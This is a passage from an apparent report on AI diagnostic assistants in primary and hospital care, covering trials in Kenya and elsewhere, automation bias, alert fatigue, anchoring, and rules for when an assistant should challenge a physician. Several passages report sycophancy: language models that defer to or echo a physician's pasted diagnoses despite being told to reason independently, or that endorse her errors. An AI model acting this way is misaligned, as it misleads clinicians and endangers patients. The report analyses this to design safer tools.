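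Two patients in the study died in circumstances that led staff to file a safety report. One was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. The clinician didn't have access to the tool, but it was running silently and had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the introductory month, when red alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The researchers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. Two cases can't show that the tool saves lives, but the infant's death shows that a correct warning can make no difference even when the clinician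 has the tool.

The 16% figure needs some caution. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, which may have made their care look more thorough than it was. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

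### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and tracked 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted as treatment failure.

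Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

The two figures probably differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics had far more visits in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of those seen without it. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. An invented example with two clinics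 shows how this can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. The trial's adjusted analysis is the better guide because it allows for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

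The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and its results make an effect that large unlikely. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician writes down, so *G*, the average gain from a correction, is small even if a few corrections matter a great deal.

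A panel of family physicians gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But these clinicians were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever or to diagnose high blood pressure.

### What "not justified" means

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. In 716 cases, the panel judged that the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically unjustified.

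Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts altogether, so the 72% figure doesn't mean that they wrongly ignored that share of the alerts. Even if the panel disapproved of all 232 decisions, its other 484 unfavorable verdicts must concern clinicians who followed the advice at least in part. The panel most likely objected to what they left out. If it approved of all 195 clinicians who followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the 805 who didn't.

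The verdicts probably mean that the panel usually thought clinicians should have done more of what the alert recommended. They don't show that 716 patients received dangerous care. The reviewers worked from the record, while the clinician had met the patient and may have had a good but unrecorded reason for leaving something out.

An alert can also be appropriate even when the clinician's diagnosis is not wrong. In the 2025 study, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours were therefore informative, but raters considered the diagnosis acceptable in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert. A clinician who learns this from experience might reasonably start to treat a red alert as a suggestion.

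### Yielding to wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this with 457 US hospital clinicians and written cases of severe breathing trouble. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and without AI advice they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did little to prevent these errors.

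Experience only partly protects physicians from an assistant's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

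Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial with a language model in 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had taken a course on using AI. Half received GPT-4o's ordinary advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 85% with the ordinary advice and 73% with the flawed advice, so the course evidently didn't fully protect physicians from errors in the advice.

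These experiments probably overstate how often a physician would abandon her own diagnosis. In most of them, the physician saw the advice along with the case, before she had committed to a diagnosis. They also included far more wrong advice than a good assistant would give.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each before reading a language model's comments, and could then revise the plan. The model was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated every patient, so the researchers could compare both versions of the health worker's plan with the physician's.

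The health workers changed their diagnoses for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to those of the physician used as the standard. This is discouraging, because software makers usually rely on a human making the final decision as a safeguard. However, these workers had much less training than a physician, and the physician used as the standard may sometimes have been wrong.

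In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans that health workers had revised with the model's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. In both Kenyan studies of the newer AI Consult, reviewers who read notes also found the clearest gains, so some of those gains may reflect better notes rather than better care.

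In their review of the older, on-request version, Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the model's harmful recommendations and only 22% of its beneficial ones. Much of this gap may reflect inertia. An audit of the most serious cases found that in most of them, the model had failed to flag a problem rather than recommending a new danger. For example, it might have endorsed an unsuitable drug that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow that kind of advice by leaving the note alone, which they did most of the time anyway, but to follow beneficial advice they usually had to change something. A sycophantic assistant is therefore dangerous even to a physician who rarely takes advice, because when it agrees with her error, the error stays in place without her doing anything.

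### Overrides and alert fatigue

Before language models arrived, prescribing software was already producing alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions, which clinicians often ignored. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 53% of such alerts, but the researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that clinicians are careless, since they may be correctly rejecting bad alerts.

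In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one that appeared during a visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders they had already seen for the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a new alert over time. This suggests that raising five points about one patient when only one matters is a bigger problem than interrupting many physicians in a month. If the breathless man's physician receives separate messages about his blood pressure, vaccinations, diet and calf, she may well skip the one about his calf.

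Clinicians who use a tool for years can also become more willing to follow it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists at a US health system that had introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism on scans. The software, an image classifier rather than a language model, marks suspicious scans with an alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. When the software found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

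The fall from 30% to 12% may mean that the radiologists learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or that they stopped checking them as carefully. The researchers can't yet tell which, because they don't have an independent reading of every scan. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none. If the software is equally accurate for all of them, at least some must be trusting it too much or too little.

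Radiologists who opened the alert previews at a moderate rate agreed with 91% of positive findings, compared with 81% for both those who seldom opened them and those who opened them very often. The researchers suggest that those who seldom looked were bypassing the software, while those who looked very often were checking it closely. An override rate alone would not distinguish these two habits, although only close checking involves weighing the evidence.

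### Trust after a false alarm or a miss

An assistant can lose a physician's trust by raising a false alarm or by staying silent when it should have spoken up. Psychologists who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon and colleagues found that frequent false alarms reduced both. Volunteers monitoring a simulated system responded less to the alarms and also trusted the silences less, although one would expect only misses to reduce reliance.

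Misses are harder for a physician to notice because no warning appears, and a green tick may make them more dangerous by suggesting that someone has checked. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, raters found a diagnostic error in one in five visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis. In three of the safety reports, the tool had failed to prevent harm to a patient, including one whose clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Physicians will be safer if they take the tick to mean that the tool found no problem in what they typed, rather than as confirmation that they are correct.

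People also tend to trust advice that agrees with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own judgement. This gives a sycophantic assistant an unfair advantage over an honest one, because the physician can't tell at the time which is right, and the one that agrees with her seems more competent.

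Physicians can keep trusting an assistant that disagrees with them if they can check its reasons. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using AICare, which predicts a patient's risk and displays the test results behind the prediction. When a prediction clashed with a clinician's intuition but had plausible evidence behind it, the clinician often reconsidered the case rather than losing faith in the system. Senior clinicians tended to challenge the system's logic, while junior ones used it to organise their thinking. The study was small and accuracy was no better with the system than without it, so the study shows that clinicians can tolerate disagreement but not that they benefit from it.

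The effect on patients is less clear. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) summarises an experiment in which people took part in a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. They thought the doctor lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. A session with a simulated doctor is very different from a visit to a real physician, but the result suggests that physicians have a reason to dislike being contradicted in front of patients. In the Kenyan trial, patients never saw the AI Consult screen, and their satisfaction was the same whether or not their clinician used it. Showing the disagreement only to the physician avoids the embarrassment, but it also means the patient doesn't learn there was any doubt.

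### Liability for an overridden warning

A physician who overrides a warning may worry about legal liability if the warning turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the system had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors tended to be more lenient if they learned how often the system was wrong. The verdicts were hypothetical, but fear of juries can still affect physicians' decisions.

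These fears give a physician a personal reason to give in to a weak warning, even when her own diagnosis is better founded. If the breathless man's physician dismisses a warning about a clot and he dies, the record may show that she clicked to acknowledge it. If she orders a scan that turns out to be unnecessary, he has some radiation and a delay, and probably nobody sues. Tests ordered out of fear would look like successful pushback in a study that counted only how often physicians followed the advice.

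The physician also remains responsible if she follows advice that turns out to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues, who developed AICare, cite the argument that opaque systems turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors they could not understand or prevent. An alert that reads only "consider pulmonary embolism" leaves her in that position. If it also mentions the patient's recent operation and swollen calf, she can examine the leg, decide for herself and record her reasons if she disagrees.

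## Whether the physician or the assistant should give a view first

Whoever gives a view second, the physician or the assistant, can anchor on the first view, and a disagreement that would have helped the patient may never appear. If the breathless man's physician types "heart failure" before the assistant has answered, its list of possible diagnoses may repeat hers. She may also repeat the list if she reads it before making her own diagnosis.

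### A chatbot with no fixed order

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let physicians choose whether to consult the assistant before or after forming their own view. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest could use only the usual sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

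The physicians had access to a model that could outscore them but gained little from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain this, because they had refined their own prompt carefully, while a fifth of the physicians with the chatbot had never used it before. Some physicians may also have dismissed good suggestions. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain, since it rests on three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians without the chatbot is 2 to 30 points.

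### Physician first or model first

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring to test whether a fixed procedure would work better. In one arm of their trial, 43 physicians solved each case with conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. In the other arm, 27 physicians gave the system the case first and answered after seeing its analysis. In both arms, the system could produce a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis and what supported or contradicted it.

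Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's analysis before giving their own diagnosis and 82% when they saw it afterward. The 75% score for conventional resources comes from the second group's answers before they saw the analysis. Those physicians considered each case twice, and part of their 7-point gain may have come from the second look. The residents in Mamede's experiment also did better when they went back over a case without software.

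The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 points. Order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care. Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on these when the model went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). But this was a secondary result, and the arms differed in more than order. Six physicians in the physician-first arm did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, and the system left out the comparison table in 10% of that arm's cases.

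Among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (8%). In all but one of those 12 cases, the score fell by a single point on a four-point scale. Scores improved about four times as often as they declined, which is a good ratio, but a lost point could mean anything from an unnecessary test to a missed blood clot.

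The paper gives the model's score when working alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% appears to be the average, which makes it the fairest comparison with the physicians' scores, and the 90% may be the median rounded up. Physicians working with the model did no better than the model alone by any of these figures.

When a model outscores physicians, those who anchor on its answers will tend to improve, so letting the model go first will look good. Anchoring would hurt them on cases the model gets wrong, but a trial in which the model averages nearly 90% contains few such cases.

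### Diagnoses that came back

During the trial, the researchers noticed that the physicians' pasted answers sometimes influenced the model's analysis, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently. To measure the effect, they took 29 cases from each arm and checked whether the physician's three diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis. In the model-first arm, the model had not received a physician's answers, so they used answers from physicians who had solved the same case in the other arm. All three diagnoses appeared in 48% of cases when the model had received them and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

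The 48% and 3% represent 14 cases and one case. All 58 cases came from two of the six patient descriptions, and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists, because Lopez and colleagues found strong content steering when they gave physicians' answers from this trial to GPT-4o.

In a survey afterwards, 97% of physicians who had answered first agreed that the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that increase probably came from reading their own diagnoses repeated in those recommendations.

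### Early and late suggestions

Researchers studied the timing of computer advice well before chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 general practitioners in England diagnose nine simulated patients. The GPs asked for each finding they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of other diagnoses that the findings they had gathered hadn't ruled out. The GPs were right in 69% of cases with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list, and only the early list was clearly better than none.

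Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected late advice to have less effect than early advice. By the time late advice arrives, a doctor has asked questions based on her first idea and may have explained away findings that didn't fit it. She may also find it hard to see the case differently.

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, found the opposite. They gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians, who used Isabel, a tool that suggests diagnoses from the symptoms a user enters. Some used it when they knew only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and others used it after reading the whole case. Their final list of diagnoses included the correct one 25% of the time with early use and 30% with late use. Early use added more diagnoses to the list (2.3 on average,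 compared with 0.9), but fewer of those additions were correct.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. People who used Isabel late in a case could enter symptoms that early users didn't yet know about, so the late suggestions were based on more information. Everyone in that study also eventually read the whole case, so an early suggestion couldn't change what evidence they ended up with. The English GPs had to decide what to ask, so an early suggestion could prompt a question they would otherwise have skipped. This explanation is uncertain, because GPs who saw the list early asked no more questions than the others, although they may have asked different ones.

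Everett's physicians also received complete written cases, so the trial couldn't measure how an early suggestion affects what a physician looks for. In practice, that effect could matter more than anything the trial measured. If the breathless man's physician already has a clot in mind when she walks in, she is more likely to compare his legs for swelling.

### Whether committing first makes physicians stubborn

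Recording an opinion before seeing the software's should protect a physician from its mistakes, but it may also make her ignore good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's verdicts alongside each image, while the other eight recorded their own answers first. After seeing the system's verdicts, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers it disagreed with.

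On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who saw the verdicts immediately did slightly better than those who committed first when the system was right (96% against 94% correct) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if seeing the verdicts first causes anchoring. Radiologists who committed first also rated the system useful for fewer images (17% against 36%), although they took about the same time per image.

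Physicians in Everett's trial changed their answers much more readily than users of the veterinary system did. This may be partly because GPT-4 gave reasons and criticised each of the physician's diagnoses, while the veterinary system showed only a yes or no with a percentage, but the tasks also differed in most other ways.

A newer study suggests that committing to a diagnosis first can even bring physicians closer to the software. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE on 82 difficult hormone disorders. PULSE combines a medically trained language model with a search of the research literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answers from the start.

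Accuracy was similar in the two groups: the leading diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases for physicians who committed to a diagnosis first, and in 45% to 62% for those who had PULSE throughout. But the correlation between the physician's success and PULSE's was higher among those who committed first, at 0.72 to 0.88 compared with 0.29 to 0.75. These physicians also corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes. The two groups contained different people, and only eleven in total, so individual differences could explain the result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that physicians will dismiss whatever they read after making up their minds.

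### Storing the model's answer before comparing

A third design avoids having either party see the other's opinion first:

1. The software sends the model the patient's findings without anyone's current diagnosis, and stores the answer where the physician can't see it. This is the independent read.
2. The physician records her own diagnosis, and ideally what she has checked and how sure she is.
3. The software compares the two and shows her where they differ.

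Suppose, as in the earlier example, the stored answer for the breathless man puts the probability of heart failure at 70% and embolism at 15%, and the physician then records heart failure alone. Her opinion lowers the probability of embolism to 9%, which still justifies a D-dimer test. The software can point out that her list omits embolism and mention his operation and swollen calf.

The stored answer also lets reviewers see how much the assistant deferred to the physician. Its estimate fell from 15% to 9% after she gave her opinion, and reviewers can ask whether her opinion deserved that much weight. In an ordinary chat that opens with her diagnosis, they would have no earlier estimate for comparison.

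The independent read and the comparison have to be separate requests to the model, since a single request containing both opinions would recreate the problem in Everett's trial. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an online demonstration that cites the trial, works this way. The model may still abandon its own opinion when it compares the two. One safeguard is to show the physician the stored list from the independent read, unaltered, whatever the result of the comparison.

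Breast screening already uses something similar on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 German screening sites where software assesses each mammogram before a radiologist reads it. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in an image that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area. She can then change her assessment or reject the alert.

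At least one radiologist used the software to read the images of 260,739 women. It rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious but displayed only 2,233 alerts, presumably in large part because radiologists had already spotted the problem in many of the others. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The software therefore interrupted fewer than one reading in a hundred, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they didn't call more women back for further tests when they used it.

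Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not a randomised trial. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote it. The readings weren't fully independent of the software, because it labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before she opened them. A missing label could have made her more alert.

A hospital could also send disagreements to someone else. In Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, software read mammograms after the usual two radiologists and flagged cases for further review, so the original readers were not the only ones judging whether their decision was wrong. This is practical for mammograms, which can wait a day or two, but less so for a patient struggling to breathe.

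### Opinions already in the record

Unlike a mammogram, a medical record usually contains someone's opinion. For the breathless man, the software would have to hide the triage label and the physician's note but keep his history of heart failure, because that history makes a flare-up more likely. It would have to separate what doctors established years ago from what somebody suspects today, and the nurse's "CHF" could mean either.

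Even if the suspected diagnoses are removed from the record, the assistant will still see the evidence that was collected because of them. For example, if the physician suspects heart failure but not a clot, the record will contain a BNP result but no D-dimer result. *CLIMB* also measured this effect in its simulated consultations, where language models played the doctors. At every turn, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the model the conversation so far, without the doctor's hypotheses. At the start, the fresh copy favoured the condition behind the patient's opening complaint over the equally severe one by 8 points. The doctor's questions mostly followed the opening complaint, and by the end of the questioning the gap was 16 points, although the uncertainty around that figure was large (2 to 29).

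Running the independent read earlier would help with this. The software could do it as soon as the nurse has recorded the man's complaint and vital signs, and ask the physician for her view before she orders tests or explains a plan to him. Penda's staff found that clinicians were reluctant to take back a plan they had explained. But an earlier read has less evidence, as Isabel's early users found, so the software would need to repeat it as results arrive. By then the physician will have seen the first comparison. If it led her to examine the man's calf or write "possible embolism" in her note, the next read will use a record that the model has influenced.

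## When an assistant should disagree, and in what form

Software that compares its own list of diagnoses with a physician's will nearly always find differences, and most aren't worth her time. Designers have to decide which differences the software should raise and how forcefully. Researchers began working on this problem in the early 1980s, when they built programs that commented on a clinician's plan instead of proposing their own.

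### Critiquing systems

ATTENDING, the first of these programs, reviewed anaesthetists' plans for patients about to have surgery. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) objected that software that simulates physicians' decisions ends up telling them how to practise medicine. He thought critiquing the physician's own plan would have social, medical and legal advantages, and a companion paper, *ATTENDING*, adds that clinicians might accept it more readily. These benefits were still only hoped for, because the program was then an experimental teaching aid for residents.

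Gertner (1994) notes in *Critiquing* that anaesthetists often have several acceptable ways to manage the same patient. If a program gives only one answer, a doctor may be irritated because she has good reason to prefer another, or she may follow it too literally. This is another reason ATTENDING started from the doctor's choices, discussed their risks, suggested alternatives and confirmed the parts it found acceptable.

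Miller's later program ICON critiqued diagnoses. A radiologist entered her proposed diagnosis and the findings from a chest X-ray. ICON then produced a discussion of how the findings related to that diagnosis and which further findings might clarify it.

ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment, originally gave recommendations. Doctors so disliked having to justify every departure from them that the developers turned the program into a critic. The new version worked out its own plan but didn't show it until the doctor had entered hers. It then listed the significant differences, and she picked the ones she wanted explained. This design is very close to the stored independent read described above. Gertner considered ONCOCIN's approach too slow and awkward for emergencies.

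The critics' comments were fairly good. HyperCritic reviewed the records of patients with high blood pressure, and its developer compared its comments with those of eight physicians who had read the same records. Its comments generally matched theirs, but it made fewer and missed several kinds of problem. Gertner's own program, TraumaTIQ, critiqued plans for treating wounds to the chest and abdomen. Her finished dissertation, also titled *Critiquing*, compares it with three trauma experts on 97 real plans. TraumaTIQ made 70% of the comments that at least two experts had made and 48% of those that only one had made. These percentages leave out comments that only TraumaTIQ made, which would include its needless challenges.

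In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested whether critiques from a computer program improve people's work. Laboratory technologists identified antibodies in patients' blood, which matters for safe transfusions. They did the reasoning themselves, and the program displayed an objection when they drew a conclusion that the data didn't support or skipped a check. They made far fewer wrong identifications than technologists who used the software without critiques. The critiques helped even on a case that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover, perhaps because the technologists had worked through the evidence and could judge each objection for themselves.

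These programs never became a normal part of medical practice. Experts had to write the rules by hand, so each program covered a narrow field, and somebody usually had to type in both the findings and the plan. Language models have largely removed both obstacles. But the old programs had the advantage that the physician's opinion didn't influence their conclusions. ONCOCIN would have reached the same plan whatever the physician had in mind. To get the same independence from a modern assistant, designers may have to hide the physician's hypothesis from it.

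### A rule for speaking up

Gertner wanted TraumaTIQ to comment only when it detected a significant problem, and to leave out anything the physician already knew, anything every user would know, and trivial differences in preference. This is sensible, but a designer still has to define "significant", which depends on how likely the physician is to be wrong and how much the error would matter.

The inequality near the start of the report judged a whole policy of pushing back. A similar one can judge a single challenge. The assistant should speak when

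*p* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *L* + *I*.

Here *p* is the chance that this particular challenge is right (earlier, it was the share of first hypotheses that are wrong). If the challenge is right, the physician acts on it with probability *h*, and the patient gains *B*. If it is wrong, she acts on it with probability *w*, and the patient loses *L*. The interruption costs *I* in either case. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the assistant should speak:

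*p* > (*w* × *L* + *I*) / (*h* × *B* + *w* × *L*).

Suppose the physician acts on half of the right challenges and a fifth of the wrong ones. Acting on a wrong one does 10 units of harm, and each interruption does 1. If the disease she has missed is dangerous and treatable, *B* might be 100, and the threshold is 3/52, or about 6%. If *B* is only 5, the threshold is 3/4.5, or about 67%.

In the earlier example, the breathless man's chance of embolism was 9% after the physician had given her opinion. Out of 100 patients like him, nine have a clot. If the assistant challenges her on all 100, she acts on the challenge for four or five of those nine, which gains 450 units on average. She also acts on it for about 18 of the 91 patients who don't have a clot, which loses 182 units, and the interruptions subtract another 100. The challenges have a net benefit of 168 units, even though 91 of them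 are wrong.

An assistant can be justified in challenging a diagnosis when the physician may have missed a dangerous, treatable disease, even if such challenges will usually be wrong. Physicians already accept the same reasoning when they test for embolism, which they usually don't find.

The disease has to be treatable as well as dangerous because *B*, like *G* in the earlier inequality, measures only the difference that the challenge makes. *B* is small when a fatal disease has no treatment, and also when the physician has confused two rashes that respond to the same cream.

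The threshold also depends on what the assistant proposes. If it suggests a D-dimer test rather than a scan, acting on a wrong challenge might do 2 units of harm instead of 10, and the threshold falls from 6% to about 3%. It depends on the physician's judgement too. If she couldn't tell right challenges from wrong ones and acted on half of each, the threshold would rise to 11%.

All of these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured every quantity in the rule for a single assistant. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives a rough comparison of the gains and losses from an assistant's comments. After physicians who had answered first saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose by a total of 102 points in the cases that improved and fell by a total of 13 in the cases that got worse. That is encouraging, even allowing for the benefit of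 a second look, but the scores don't measure benefit to patients.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the patients it gives a 9% chance of embolism have one. If it estimates 9% when the true figure is 3%, then with the numbers above, each challenge does about 1.4 units of net harm instead of the expected 1.7 units of gain. If it estimates 3% when the true figure is 9%, it doesn't challenge the diagnosis and misses that 1.7-unit gain.

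For dangerous diseases, the threshold for disagreeing is so low that a small error in the estimated probability of disease can change whether the assistant speaks up. A designer would need outcomes for roughly a hundred similar patients to tell a true rate of 3% from one of 9% with reasonable confidence. When the threshold is 67%, confusing those two rates makes no difference, because the assistant would stay silent at either one.

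A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to *p*, as the radiology experiment by Geduk and colleagues suggests. If sycophancy toward the physician's hypothesis lowers the assistant's estimate for embolism from 15% to 3%, the assistant will follow the rule and not mention the clot. It would be safer to start from the stored independent read and then openly adjust that figure for her opinion.

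An assistant's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how often its objections are right. Suppose its leading diagnosis is correct for 80% of patients and the physician's for 85%, and their errors are unrelated. Only the assistant is right for 12% of patients, and only the physician for 17%. So the assistant is right in only 41% of the cases where exactly one of them is. A designer who set *p* at 80% because the assistant scored 80% on a benchmark would have it speak up far too often about minor matters.

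### Four forms of challenge

An assistant can raise the possibility of a clot more or less forcefully:

1. It can list embolism below heart failure in the differential diagnosis, without comment.
2. It can ask about a finding, such as whether the swelling in the left calf is new since the hip operation.
3. It can state that it disagrees and give the evidence.
4. It can require the physician to acknowledge the warning before she continues, as AI Consult's red alerts do.

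More forceful challenges are harder to overlook, but they take more time and are more likely to push the physician into a mistake. The table below applies the speaking-up rule to each form of challenge, with *B* at 100 and *L* at 10. The values of *h*, *w* and *I* are again invented. The last four columns show the expected net benefit of one challenge when it has a 2%, 9%, 30% or 60% chance of being right.

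| Form | *h* | *w* | *I* | 2% | 9% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the alternative | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| Ask about a finding | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 23.3 |
| State the disagreement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | −2.0 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| Require acknowledgement | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 | −9.5 | −4.4 | 10.9 | 32.8 |

With these numbers, the assistant should say nothing at 2%, ask a question at 9%, state its disagreement at 30% and require acknowledgement at 60%. Other numbers would move the boundaries, but forceful challenges will generally need a higher probability because they do more harm each time the assistant is wrong. When *B* is only 5, requiring acknowledgement isn't worthwhile even if the assistant is certain, because the harm from the interruption exceeds the expected gain.

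The question does well at 9% because the table assumes it rarely misleads the physician. That is plausible when she can answer it by looking at the man's leg, since if the challenge is wrong, she will usually find out before she orders anything. It is less plausible for a question that only a scan could answer.

A question can also understate the assistant's disagreement, a drawback the table leaves out. If the assistant puts the chance of a clot at 60% but only asks about the calf, the physician may not realise that it considers a clot more likely than not. The wording should therefore give her a fair idea of the probability.

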